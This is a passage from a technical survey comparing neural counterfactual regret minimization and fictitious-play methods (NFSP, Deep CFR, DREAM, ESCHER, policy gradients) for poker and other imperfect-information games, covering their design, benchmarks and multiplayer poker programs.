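The two memories discard old data differently. The value network has to respond to the opponents' current averages, so its memory keeps only the most recent decisions (200,000 in the Leduc experiments). The policy network has to learn an average over all of training, so its memory of 2 million decisions uses reservoir sampling. Once the memory is full, the $n$th decision enters with probability 2 million divided by $n$ and replaces a random entry. After 20 million decisions, each has the same 10% chance of still being in memory. If the program kept only the latest 2 million, the average would cover just the last tenth of training. Heinrich and Silver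 tried this, and the strategies diverged.

The mixing parameter $\eta$ sets how often each player uses its best response instead of its average strategy. If every player always used its average strategy, the value networks would get the right data, but the policy networks would have no best responses to learn from. With $\eta = 1$, every player always uses its best response, so all the hands come from a few rapidly changing strategies. NFSP then becomes DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and in Leduc neither its latest strategy nor its average approached equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver set $\eta = 0.1$, so nine hands in ten come from a slowly changing average. The opponents' best responses in the remaining hands act as a forecast of where the averages will move next, much as in anticipatory fictitious play.

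*Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) applies this design to a game between a patrolling drone and an attacker, because ordinary reinforcement learning made the players' strategies cycle. Its value network uses Double DQN, in which one network picks the best next action and another estimates that action's value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

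### Deep CFR

Deep CFR replaces CFR's regret table with one network per player and its table of average strategies with another network. It updates the players in turn:

1. The program runs a fixed number of external-sampling traversals for player $i$ (10,000 per iteration in flop hold'em). At every decision, the network of the player who is acting outputs a number for each action, and regret matching turns these into probabilities.
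2. At player $i$'s own decisions, the program tries every action. It records how much more each one earned than the player's current mixture and stores these differences, with the iteration number, in player $i$'s advantage memory.
3. At the opponent's decisions, it stores the opponent's current probabilities in a strategy memory and draws one action.
4. After the traversals, it discards player $i$'s network and trains a new one, from random weights, on the whole advantage memory.
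5. After the last iteration, it trains one more network on the strategy memory. This is the average strategy, and it is the output.

In step 4, the new network $V$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,t \sum_a \left(\tilde r^{\,t}(a) - V(I, a)\right)^2\right]$$

over the stored samples, where $\tilde r^{\,t}$ is a recorded difference and $t$ is the iteration that produced it. The number that minimises a squared error is the weighted mean. If the memory holds samples of 2, $-1$ and 0.5 for one action from iterations 1, 2 and 3, the best prediction is $(2 - 2 + 1.5)/6 = 0.25$. Linear CFR's table would hold the sum, 1.5. The factor of 6 is the same for every action at that information set, so regret matching gives the same strategy.

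The recorded differences are advantages, which are counterfactual regrets divided by the probability that chance and the opponents lead to the information set. In the first iteration of three-player Kuhn poker, player 1's king had a regret of 15.5 (in 96ths of a chip) for betting at the start and 7 for calling after a bet and a fold. Chance and the opponents lead to these two decisions with probabilities $\tfrac{24}{96}$ and $\tfrac{6}{96}$, so the advantages are 0.65 and 1.17 chips. In a long game, these probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes the regrets hard for a network to fit, while advantages stay on the scale of the pot. The program still gives more weight to iterations in which the opponents lead to an information set more often, because it visits the set more often on those iterations and so records more samples.

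Brown and colleagues made two other choices to limit the network's errors. First, they trained a new network on every iteration, which gave a clearly better final strategy than updating the old one. They suspect that the old network gets stuck as its targets change. Second, when no action has a positive predicted advantage, Deep CFR takes the action with the highest predicted advantage instead of choosing at random. With exact tables, choosing at random there rarely does much harm. But a network can wrongly predict that every advantage is slightly below zero, and choosing at random could then mean taking a terrible action, such as folding the best hand.

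### Removing the average-strategy network

The strategy memory and the last network add their own errors to those of the advantage networks. Steinberger (2019) proved in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that even if the last network fits the memory perfectly, its output may differ from the true average strategy, because the memory holds only a finite sample of the strategies played.

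His version keeps every advantage network instead. Before each hand, the player draws one of its past networks, choosing the one from iteration $t$ with probability proportional to $t$, and follows that network's strategy to the end of the hand. This gives the correct average without a weighting formula. For example, a network that never checks can't be in use after the player has checked, so its choices there don't count. If the advantage networks are exact, the result is linear CFR's average strategy.

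To find the explicit probabilities at an information set, a program runs every stored network over the player's earlier decisions and weights each network's strategy by its probability of reaching that set. This takes a few seconds in poker. Storing 25,000 networks takes 10 gigabytes, whereas one player's strategy memory took about 25 gigabytes in Steinberger's largest experiment. The program has to keep all the networks, because when Steinberger kept only a random subset, progress stalled and the results oscillated.

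Steinberger also measured how much Deep CFR's average network differed from the average strategy it was supposed to copy, in a version of flop hold'em with five shared cards. The differences in probability, summed over all actions, came to 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. The error is probably larger at later decisions because fewer hands reach them, which leaves the network with fewer examples.

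### Learning without a simulator

External sampling tries every action at a decision, so it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier point in a hand and play on from the same cards. Outcome sampling doesn't need a simulator, but its estimates are very noisy. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) report in *DREAM* that Single Deep CFR performed poorly when they simply swapped in outcome sampling.

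DREAM adds a baseline network, which serves the same purpose as the running averages that Schmid and colleagues used as baselines. The network takes every player's cards as input, so it can value a position much more accurately than a player could. The program uses it only in training. During play, the program relies on the advantage networks, which take only a single player's information as input.

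The baseline network learns from stored moves to predict the reward plus its own estimate of the next position's value, averaged over the next player's current strategy. Unlike the advantage network, it keeps its weights from one iteration to the next, because its targets change only slightly. DREAM cannot use baselines for the deal itself, since that would require knowing how the game draws cards. DREAM stores all the advantage networks to represent the average strategy, as Single Deep CFR does.

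DREAM still has to divide by the probability that the player's sampled actions led to an information set. Its regret bound contains the factor $(|A|/\epsilon)^d$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the share of random exploration and $d$ is the largest number of decisions one player can face in a hand. With three actions, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and five decisions, the factor is 7,776.

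McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, removed this division with two changes. First, the program takes its regret estimate straight from a value network $q$ that sees the whole position $h$:

$$\hat r(I, a) = q(h, a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma_i(I, a')\, q(h, a').$$

Second, the learning player samples actions from a fixed strategy, such as choosing uniformly, while the others use their current strategies. On average, the estimate equals the counterfactual regret times $w(I)$, the probability that the fixed strategy takes the actions leading to $I$. Under uniform sampling, a player who has made three earlier choices between two actions has $w(I) = \tfrac18$. DREAM would multiply such samples by 8 to compensate. ESCHER doesn't need to, because $w(I)$ is the same for every action at $I$ and on every iteration, so it cancels in regret matching.

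ESCHER greatly reduces the variance, but its value network has to be accurate. If an action is worth 3 chips and the network predicts 2.5, DREAM's records still average 3, because it uses the prediction only as a baseline. ESCHER records 2.5 every time, so more samples don't correct the error. ESCHER therefore retrains the value network on separate hands in every iteration, which takes more computation. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a player who acts uniformly at random also seldom reaches the situations that matter. McAleer and colleagues note that, in theory, a better strategy would reach all of a player's information sets about equally often, but they leave open how to find one.

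### Discounting and clipping

These methods imitate vanilla or linear CFR, because a network trained on a memory of samples can only learn a weighted average of them. CFR+ and discounted CFR also depend on the order of the regrets. If an action's regrets are $-2$ and then 1, CFR+ raises the total from $-2$ to 0, then adds 1 and ends at 1. In the opposite order, it ends at 0. A memory holding both samples gives the same average either way.

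Xu and colleagues therefore empty the advantage memory at the start of every iteration and let the previous network carry the history. For each new sample $\hat r$, the target for the new network is

$$\max\left(R^{t-1}(I, a), 0\right)\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha + 1} + \hat r(I, a),$$

where $R^{t-1}$ is the previous network's output and $\alpha = 2$. This clips and discounts the old total before it adds the new sample. Clipping the sum for each sample instead would bring back the problem that hurt sampled CFR+. In a second version, which imitates PDCFR+, another network learns the latest advantages, and the program adds its output as a prediction before it chooses the next strategy. Both versions reduce noise with a baseline network like DREAM's.

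Xu and colleagues' program empties the memory, so an iteration in which the opponents rarely reach an information set counts as much at that set as one in which they often do. Deep CFR gives more weight to iterations in which the opponents reach the set often. Xu and colleagues treat their method as a weighted form of CFR.

Starting from the previous network also saves training time, but the new network inherits the old one's errors, and discounting does little to remove them. At $\alpha = 2$, the discount factor is $\tfrac12$ on the second iteration but $\tfrac{100}{101}$ on the eleventh. About 90% of an error in the total after iteration 10 would remain however long the program ran, unless the total fell below zero and clipping erased the error. Deep CFR trains each network from scratch on the original samples, so one bad network does not directly corrupt the next one's targets.

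### Where the errors enter

NFSP needs two things to be accurate, the best response and the average. Leslie and Collins's convergence result allows some error in both. *DiffFP* (2025) gives the condition, in which the averages must follow

$$\bar\sigma_i^{k+1} \in (1 - \alpha_{k+1})\,\bar\sigma_i^k + \alpha_{k+1}\left(BR_{\varepsilon_k}(\bar\sigma_{-i}^k) + M_i^{k+1}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_{k+1}$ is the step size, $BR_{\varepsilon_k}$ is any response within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best one, and $M_i^{k+1}$ is an error in the averaging. The gap $\varepsilon_k$ must shrink to zero. The averaging errors must cancel out over time, which random errors can do but consistent ones cannot, such as those of a network that always plays one hand slightly too aggressively.

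Heinrich and Silver tested such errors by adding them to the exact method, XFP, on Leduc. At each step of the best-response calculation, they sometimes passed back the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise gave worse strategies, but the strategies kept improving at every noise level. With a constant step size in the averaging, which overweights recent play, performance levelled off instead of diverging. Fictitious play therefore seems to degrade gradually as errors grow, at least in a small two-player game.

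CFR depends on small differences between actions. Near an equilibrium, the actions that a player mixes are almost equally good, so their average advantages are close to zero, although a single sample can be as large as the pot. Suppose the true averages are 0.02 chips for betting and 0.01 for checking. Under regret matching, the player then bets two thirds of the time. If the network underestimates betting by 0.01 and overestimates checking by 0.01, the player bets one third of the time. NFSP's value network also has to compare nearly equal actions, but it only has to rank them, because the mixture comes from counting past best responses and doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

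A wrong choice between nearly equal actions adds little regret on any one iteration, but an error that persists keeps the average regret from reaching zero. Brown and colleagues proved that Deep CFR's average regret eventually falls below a constant proportional to the square root of the network's excess squared error, so halving this bound requires cutting the error to a quarter. The constant also grows with the number of information sets, which makes the bound far too loose to be useful for a game as large as hold'em.

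As with the sampled methods, errors in the average do more harm in NFSP than in Deep CFR, which uses its average network only after training ends. In principle, fictitious play could drop its average network, as Single Deep CFR does. Rudolph and colleagues note that fictitious play's average strategy is equivalent to drawing one past best response at random before each game. But computing each best response requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. NFSP avoids this by continually adjusting one value network, so it has no finished best responses to store.

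### Running the methods with three or more players

Most of these algorithms need only small changes for extra players, but every poker network needs a larger input, partly because it has to record folds. Heinrich and Silver describe a Leduc situation with 30 numbers and leave out folds, since a fold ends a two-player hand. With folds added, the same scheme needs 62 numbers for three players and the eight-card deck.

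NFSP otherwise runs unchanged, with one agent per seat. Each agent picks its mode separately and samples from its own policy network, so the value networks learn against opponents that act almost independently. NFSP thus largely keeps the independence between opponents that distinguishes fictitious play from CFR in multiplayer games.

Deep CFR's advantage networks also carry over to multiplayer games, but its strategy memory does not. While player 1 is learning, player 3's actions affect how often the memory records player 2's strategy, which is the weighting problem that Gibson encountered in sampled CFR. ESCHER and the method of Xu and colleagues have the same problem because they also collect the average strategy from the other players' moves.

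Xu and colleagues also assume a two-player zero-sum game. One value network estimates what player 1 will earn, and the program flips the sign for player 2. This doesn't work with three players, because knowing that player 1 will lose two chips doesn't tell you how players 2 and 3 will split them.

| Method | Networks | How it collects data | What must change for three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Value and policy network per player | Single hands | Nothing |
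| Deep CFR | Advantage network per player, one average network | External sampling | Weights in the strategy memory |
| Single Deep CFR | Every past advantage network | External sampling | Nothing |
| DREAM | Every past advantage network, baseline network per player | Single hands | Nothing |
| ESCHER | Regret network per player, value network, average network | Single hands | Strategy weights, value estimates for each player |
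| Xu and colleagues | Advantage network per player, value network, average network | Single hands | Strategy weights, value estimates for each player |

Steinberger and colleagues wrote DREAM for any number of players, but they claim convergence to equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games. Storing the networks avoids the weighting problem because each player draws from its own past strategies, whatever the others did. Since the players draw independently, they play their average strategies, not the approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that low regret guarantees.

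## Benchmark comparisons of the neural versions

Researchers have tested neural versions of CFR and fictitious play against each other only in two-player games, and the rankings conflict. Deep CFR beat NFSP at poker in 2019. In 2025, NFSP did better than ESCHER, another neural form of CFR, on board and dice games. General-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms usually beat both.

### Deep CFR against NFSP at poker

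In 2016, Heinrich and Silver reported that NFSP came close to the performance of superhuman programs built with expert knowledge of poker in two-player limit hold'em. NFSP was still the leading neural method when Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR, so they used it as the main comparison. They gave it the same network as Deep CFR, searched over its settings and reported its best result. Their version of NFSP was much less exploitable on Leduc poker than the original.

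In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached a NashConv, a measure of exploitability, of 37 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, and NFSP reached 47. Five runs of Deep CFR differed by only about 2 mbb, so the gap between the methods is probably not due to chance. Deep CFR also needed fewer samples, but its lead in running time was smaller because both methods spend most of their time training networks.

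In limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues compared the programs by playing matches instead. Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 2. Both programs also played three opponents trained with ordinary CFR on simplified versions of the game that grouped similar situations together. The table shows the winnings in mbb per hand.

| Groups in the opponent's table | NFSP | Deep CFR | Difference |
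|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | $-40$ | $+6$ | 46 |
| 33 million | $-49$ | $-6$ | 43 |
| 330 million | $-55$ | $-11$ | 44 |

The differences are almost the same as the margin in the direct match, so Deep CFR's lead did not depend on a favorable matchup. The lead is also large, since professional players consider about 50 mbb per hand a significant gap in skill.

### What the 2019 test showed about fictitious play

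Brown and colleagues claimed that fictitious play converges more slowly than counterfactual regret minimization. Ganzfried objected that this might not hold for other versions of the two algorithms, other games or more players.

Implementation details can matter more than the choice between regret matching and best responses. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Deep CFR's final exploitability in flop hold'em rose by about 50% when they stopped retraining its network from scratch on every iteration. It rose by as much when Deep CFR chose at random wherever no action had a positive predicted advantage. Either change would put Deep CFR at roughly 55 mbb, worse than NFSP's 47. Steinberger later beat Deep CFR in direct matches just by removing its average-strategy network.

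His point about other games is weaker, at least for two players. Rudolph and colleagues ran exact, table-based versions of both algorithms on four board games: phantom tic-tac-toe, Dark Hex, and an "abrupt" version of each. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the players cannot see each other's moves, and a player who picks an occupied cell must choose again. Dark Hex works the same way, but each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a three-by-three board. In the abrupt versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets $-1$, so exploitability (half of NashConv) runs from 0 to 1. The table shows exploitability after 512 iterations.

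| Game | Fictitious play | Vanilla CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |

In the first three games, fictitious play was 6 to 18 times as exploitable as vanilla CFR, and discounted CFR was far less exploitable than either. In Dark Hex, by contrast, the first player can always win without randomising, and every algorithm found a strategy that does so.

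These results agree with Ganzfried's own finding that CFR did better in the larger two-player zero-sum matrix games. Brown and colleagues were therefore probably right about two-player zero-sum games in general, although their poker experiments alone could not establish this, and they tested no games with three or more players.

### Policy gradients against both families

Policy-gradient methods train a network to output action probabilities, raising the probability of actions that earned more than expected. The best known is PPO, which limits how far the strategy can move in one update. Many researchers had dismissed these methods for games with hidden information, because two learners that keep adjusting to each other tend to cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An entropy bonus, which rewards the network for randomising, can damp the cycles.

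Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had used poor settings, so they ran seven neural algorithms on the four board games and on Liar's Dice, a bidding game in which each player had two hidden five-sided dice. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets each, but their software can compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

Three of the algorithms were policy-gradient methods: PPO, PPG and MMD. NFSP represented fictitious play and ESCHER represented CFR. The other two were PSRO, which collects best responses and mixes them, and R-NaD, which an earlier team had used for the board game Stratego.

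Tuning covered 50 randomly chosen settings for each game and algorithm, with three random seeds per setting. The best five settings were then run again with ten new seeds each. In total there were 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some games but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most games, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking, although NFSP did worse in them than expected from its exploitability.

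A CFR method beat a fictitious-play method in Brown and colleagues' test, but the order was reversed in Rudolph and colleagues' test. However, Rudolph and colleagues did not test Deep CFR, and exact CFR did far better than exact fictitious play on three of their games. ESCHER's poor results therefore reflect its way of learning from samples more than CFR itself.

Its uniform sampling is a likely cause. In phantom tic-tac-toe, a player has nine cells to choose from at first, then eight, then seven. A learner that chooses uniformly makes any particular sequence of three choices in only one game in 504, so it rarely samples the sequences that good players would follow.

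Rudolph and colleagues warn against reading too much into their ranking. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version from each family, and exploitability was still falling for all the algorithms after 10 million steps. They had also predicted that policy gradients would perform best, and they did all the tuning themselves, so they published every run for others to check.

NFSP might have done better with a learning rate below the range that Rudolph and colleagues searched. Its default rate of 0.01 came from an example for Leduc poker, and they tried values from one eighth of that to eight times it, or 0.00125 to 0.08. They trained every algorithm with the Adam optimizer, which Brown and colleagues had used to train Deep CFR at a rate of 0.001.

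Poor hyperparameter settings probably hurt the results of policy gradient methods in earlier work. The best entropy bonuses in these experiments were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who used a default would have gotten a much more exploitable strategy and might have blamed the algorithm.

### Small games favour neural CFR

Xu and colleagues found a different ranking on eight small two-player games, from Kuhn poker with 12 information sets to a version of Battleship with 81,027. They gave each algorithm a small network and 10 million hands. The neural CFR methods, including DREAM and their own two, generally converged faster than NFSP. Two older policy-gradient methods got close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker but did poorly in the harder games.

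Xu and colleagues tuned their own methods by searching 25 combinations of two parameters, but took NFSP's settings from an earlier report. Those settings gave NFSP's value network a memory of 1,000,000 decisions and its policy network a memory of 500,000, whereas Heinrich and Silver had made the policy network's memory ten times as large as the value network's.

Xu and colleagues also had four neural CFR methods play flop hold'em against five rule-based programs with different styles. Each method trained on 100 million hands and then played 20,000. Their own two methods won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand, where the big blind is 100 chips. DREAM lost 2.0, with a margin of error of 3.1. A version of Deep CFR that learned only from single hands lost 7.8.

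They left NFSP out of this test because it had done badly on the small games, but it could well have finished ahead of at least one of the CFR methods. Brown and colleagues' NFSP had a NashConv of 47 mbb in flop hold'em, so a player who used it in both seats could lose at most about 24 mbb per hand to any opponent. The single-hand version of Deep CFR lost 78 mbb per hand to simple rule-based programs, though the two studies used different networks and amounts of training.

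In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) present fast game simulators and test several algorithms on them. Deep CFR almost converged within 100 iterations on two-player Kuhn poker but struggled on Leduc poker. PPO and PQN, a method that learns action values from many parallel games, both oscillated when trained by plain self-play.

Reddi and colleagues then built two hybrids that use PPO or PQN to learn NFSP's best responses. The hybrids did better than plain PPO and PQN in both games but did not reach equilibrium in Leduc. Averaging therefore helped policy gradients here, whereas Rudolph and colleagues got strong results without it. A larger entropy bonus may have had the same effect in their experiments.

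In two-player Texas hold'em, the hybrids usually lost to ReBeL despite training on twice as many samples. ReBeL combines a value network with CFR-based search, which let it plan ahead during each hand. The hybrids could not do this, so the result is a weak test of fictitious play.

### Less noise in policy gradients

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on PPO by removing a source of noise. PPO scores an action partly by what happens later in the same game, including the players' random choices. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 picks heads and player 2, without seeing this, picks by flipping a fair coin. Heads is worth 0, but PPO can score it $+1$ or $-1$, even if its value estimates are perfect.

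VRPO trains a network that sees all the hidden information and estimates the value of every action. It then averages these values, weighted by the next player's action probabilities, so in this example it records 0. DREAM's baseline network does much the same for CFR. Noise from sampling actions matters more in games with hidden information, because good players keep randomising even after training ends.

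Fan and Farina tested VRPO on Liar's Dice and the abrupt versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex. Its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned policy-gradient methods, for about 5% more computation. Fan and Farina's versions of the older methods did better than those in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, so the 7,000 runs in those experiments had still left room for tuning.

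In two-player no-limit hold'em, VRPO beat Slumbot, a strong program from a project that computes poker strategies with CFR, by 33 mbb per hand over a million hands, with a margin of error of 19. Fan and Farina do not call the win decisive, but VRPO used no search during play. Fan and Farina compared VRPO's exploitability only with that of other policy-gradient methods, so its advantage over NFSP and neural CFR is inferred from Rudolph and colleagues' ranking.

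### Why the rankings disagree

The table lists the games and results for the four studies that included both neural CFR and some form of NFSP.

| Study | Games | Information sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Flop and limit hold'em | Over $10^9$ and $10^{14}$ | Deep CFR ahead of NFSP |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight small games | 12 to 81,027 | Neural CFR generally ahead of NFSP, older policy gradients weak |
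| Rudolph and colleagues | Four board games, Liar's Dice | 6 to 27 million | Policy gradients first, NFSP usually behind, ESCHER uncompetitive |
| Reddi and colleagues | Kuhn and Leduc poker | 12 and 936 | Deep CFR strong on Kuhn and weak on Leduc, NFSP hybrids ahead of plain PPO and PQN |

**Training relative to game size.** The largest of Xu and colleagues' small games had 81,027 information sets, so 10 million hands provided more than 100 for each. The algorithms could return to the same situations many times and work out precise probabilities. Rudolph and colleagues allowed 10 million steps in games with up to 27 million information sets, so most situations came up rarely or never. This favors a method that learns a reasonable strategy quickly and applies it to new situations, even if it would never become very precise.

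The short runs put NFSP at a particular disadvantage. With its usual setting, only a tenth of the hands add to the memory for the average strategy. In a run of 10 million moves, NFSP therefore trains its average-strategy network, which is its final output, on only about one million.

In Kuhn poker, each player makes at most two decisions, while in phantom tic-tac-toe a player can make five or more. In longer games, the corrections that DREAM applies to single playthroughs become noisier, and ESCHER's uniform sampling strays further from good play. NFSP and PPO avoid both problems because they learn from playthroughs of their own strategies.

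In Brown and colleagues' test, Deep CFR used a simulator, while NFSP learned from single hands. A simulator probably helps a lot, but none of these studies isolated its effect. With a simulator, Deep CFR reached a NashConv of 37 mbb in flop hold'em, so it could lose at most about 19 mbb per hand on average. Xu and colleagues' version without a simulator lost 78 mbb per hand to rule-based programs, though it also had a different network and training schedule.

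Each study tuned its algorithms differently, and changing a single setting could affect results more than switching algorithms. Deep CFR's exploitability in flop hold'em was 21% lower than NFSP's, but one poor design choice raised Deep CFR's exploitability by about 50%.

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the worst possible opponent, while a match shows only how it does against particular opponents. NFSP lost 55 mbb per hand to the largest tabular strategy in limit hold'em, so it was at least that exploitable, but a better opponent might have won much more. The comparison also depends on how computation is measured, since Deep CFR's lead over NFSP was larger when Brown and colleagues counted samples than when they counted hours.

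### Neural methods with three or more players

There seems to be no published test of neural CFR against NFSP with three or more players. Existing multiplayer results each cover one family of algorithms or use a single small game.

The closest comparison is in a Japanese paper by Kawamura, Mizukami and Tsuruoka (2016), *多人数不完全情報ゲームにおける仮想自己対戦を用いた強化学習* ("Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Multiplayer Imperfect Information Games"). They chose fictitious self-play because CFR+ tables would take too much memory in hold'em with three or more players. Their experiments used softmax regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. It reached an approximate equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, and CFR+ strategies won less and less from it as training went on. This shows that the fictitious-play method improved, but it doesn't compare two neural methods, because the CFR+ opponent was exact. The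 same group later studied NFSP in *Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Imperfect Information Games with Many Players* (2018).

Rudolph and colleagues also list an earlier NFSP variant, NFSP-PLT, which was tested on three-player and six-player poker, but without exact exploitability measurements.

Reddi and colleagues tested their NFSP hybrids on several games that need more than two players, including Werewolf, in which six players have hidden roles; Kemps, a card game for teams of two; and Bluff, a card game also known as Cheat. The opponent was always an earlier PPO hybrid that had trained for half as long. The hybrids had a clear advantage in Werewolf but failed to break even in Kemps and Bluff, partly because many games ran out of time and ended in draws. The tests included no CFR method, so they show only whether further training helped.

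The strongest multiplayer result came from policy gradients. Dou Dizhu is a three-player card game in which one player, the Landlord, faces two Peasants who win or lose together but cannot see each other's cards. It has at least $10^{53}$ information sets. Fan and Farina argue that CFR methods are impractical for Dou Dizhu because of its long hands, many legal actions and enormous amount of hidden information.

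VRPO trained for about 55 hours on four graphics cards. Across 100,000 deals of DouDizhu, it won 0.152 points per deal against PerfectDou, the previous best program, and 0.286 against DouZero, another program trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody can compute the equilibrium gap in a game this large. The result may also not carry over to poker with three independent players, because the two Peasants in DouDizhu share an interest.

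DREAM and NFSP would be the fairest pair for a first multiplayer test, for instance on three-player Leduc poker, because both learn from single hands and neither needs changes for a third player. The test would need several versions of each method to show much about CFR and fictitious play themselves, because design choices may affect the results as much as the underlying algorithm does. In Ganzfried's random matrix games with three or more players, exact CFR's average error was at most 46% larger than exact fictitious play's, and a single design choice raised Deep CFR's exploitability by about as much.

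## Poker programs for three to six players

Researchers have used both CFR and fictitious play to compute strategies for Texas hold'em with three or more players. The main fictitious-play project measured how much a player could gain by deviating from its strategies but did not test them in matches. The CFR programs beat strong opponents, including professionals, but nobody knows how far their strategies are from equilibrium.

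### Fictitious play at the end of a tournament

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2008), in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold’em Tournaments*, computed strategies for the last three players in a small online tournament. The players have 13,500 chips between them and compete for prizes of $50, $30 and $20. The forced bets, called the small and big blinds, are 300 and 600 chips.

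These blinds are so large that good players mostly either bet everything ("jam") or fold before any shared cards appear. Ganzfried and Sandholm allowed only these two choices. Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen had already studied this restriction with two players and found that it lowers a player's chance of winning by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The restriction reduces each hand of play to only 1,014 information sets, because there are 169 kinds of starting hand and the three players face one, two and three betting situations respectively. No player acts twice in a hand, so fictitious play can average the action probabilities at each information set without the weights that XFP needs.

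The program also has to work out what chips are worth in prize money. Suppose the stacks are 5,000, 4,900 and 100. The player with 100 folds, the player with 5,000 goes all in, and the player with 4,900 would have an even chance of winning by calling. Calling leads to first place half the time and third place the other half, for an average of $35. Folding almost guarantees first or second place, with about equal chances, for an average of $40. In a single hand played for money, the two choices would be equally good.

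Ganzfried and Sandholm divided the tournament into 946 states, one for each way of splitting the chips in multiples of 300. Their program works as follows:

1. It estimates each state's value to each player with the Independent Chip Model, a formula popular among poker players that sets the chance of winning equal to the player's share of the chips.
2. At each state, it runs fictitious play on a single hand, using the values of the states that could follow as payoffs. It stops when no player can gain more than a small tolerance.
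3. It replaces each state's values with the players' expected winnings under the new strategies, then goes back to step 2.

The repeated updating in step 3 is called value iteration. The program stopped after 21 rounds of several hours each, when no value changed by more than $0.05. By then the tolerance within each hand was $0.001, and fictitious play usually met it in several hundred iterations.

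A year later, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information* that this method can settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium. Suppose the program starts by valuing every state with three players left at $100, which is more than first prize. The players then fold nearly every hand to keep all three in the tournament, so every state keeps its value of $100 and the program stops. But if everyone folded forever, the tournament would never end and nobody would win a prize.

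They therefore wrote a program to check the finished strategies by computing each player's best response to the other two over the whole tournament. This problem has 2,838 states, because the player can sit in any of three positions at each of the 946 stack combinations. The program starts from the player's existing strategy, calculates exactly what it earns, switches to a different action wherever that would earn more, and repeats until no switch helps.

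This check showed that no player could gain more than $0.049, about 0.05% of the $100 prize pool, from any starting position. It covered only switches to other jam-or-fold strategies. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that the strategies are also close to equilibrium when players can make smaller bets. Proving this is harder than with two players, partly because two opponents could collude.

The check also led to a better algorithm, which calculates each state's value by following the new strategies to the end of the tournament. In the folding example, this would correct the values, because nobody ever wins a prize. If the new algorithm converges, the result is an equilibrium. The new algorithm reached a gap of $0.05 in about a third of the time the original method took.

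Fictitious play converged at every state in every round, which is about 20,000 three-player hands in the first project alone. No theorem guarantees this convergence, and Ganzfried and Sandholm suggested that poker tournaments may belong to a wider class of games where fictitious play always converges. They also described a low-regret algorithm for the tournament but left it out of their experiments, so they did not compare it with fictitious play.

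The whole jam-or-fold tournament has fewer than a million information sets, far fewer than three-player limit hold'em. Abou Risk and Szafron rejected the same approach for limit hold'em, where they could not compute best responses, and used CFR instead.

### CFR in the Annual Computer Poker Competition

CFR needs no best responses, but its table must fit in memory, so Abou Risk and Szafron had to simplify the game drastically. Even with hands sorted into only two classes per betting round, the table took more than 32 gigabytes. Their program PR2 used those two classes and tracked its hand's class in every round, which gave 16 possible sequences of classes by the last round.

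Another program, IR16, used 16 classes in each round but forgot the classes from earlier rounds. This breaks the perfect-recall assumption behind CFR's regret bound, yet IR16 did better against strong opponents. It earned 57 mbb per hand and won the tournament in which PR2 came sixth.

IR16 also won both three-player events at the 2009 Annual Computer Poker Competition, earning 319 mbb per hand against programs from other teams. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 500 mbb per hand, since they pay one and a half big blinds every three hands.

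A modified version of IR16 came second, with 299 mbb per hand. It switched to a separate strategy in some common situations where one player had folded before the first shared cards. About 70% of the hands that IR16 played against copies of itself were down to two players by then. After that fold, the players are in a two-player zero-sum game, where CFR is guaranteed to converge and a much finer grouping of hands fits in memory. The separate strategies improved PR2 but made IR16 slightly worse, perhaps because they relied on rough guesses about which hands the players would still hold.

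Gibson then led development of the group's three-player programs. Between 2010 and 2013 they won six of the seven events they entered and came second in the other. The competition ranks programs either by total winnings or by an instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the program with the lowest winnings. The second place came in a 2011 total-winnings event, where the group tried a program that changed strategy to win more money from weak opponents. It won 171 mbb per hand, while a rival called Sartre3p won 266.

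Gibson also played his group's instant-runoff programs from all five years against each other. The table gives each program's average winnings, with a margin of error of 3 mbb, and the size of the largest simplified game the group solved for it.

| Program | Information sets | Sampling method | Winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Up to 155 million | Chance sampling | $-29$ |
| 2010 | 266 million | Chance sampling | $-16$ |
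| 2011 | 5.9 billion | Chance sampling | 4 |
| 2012 | 2.5 billion | External sampling | 14 |
| 2013 | 38.8 billion | Pure CFR | 27 |

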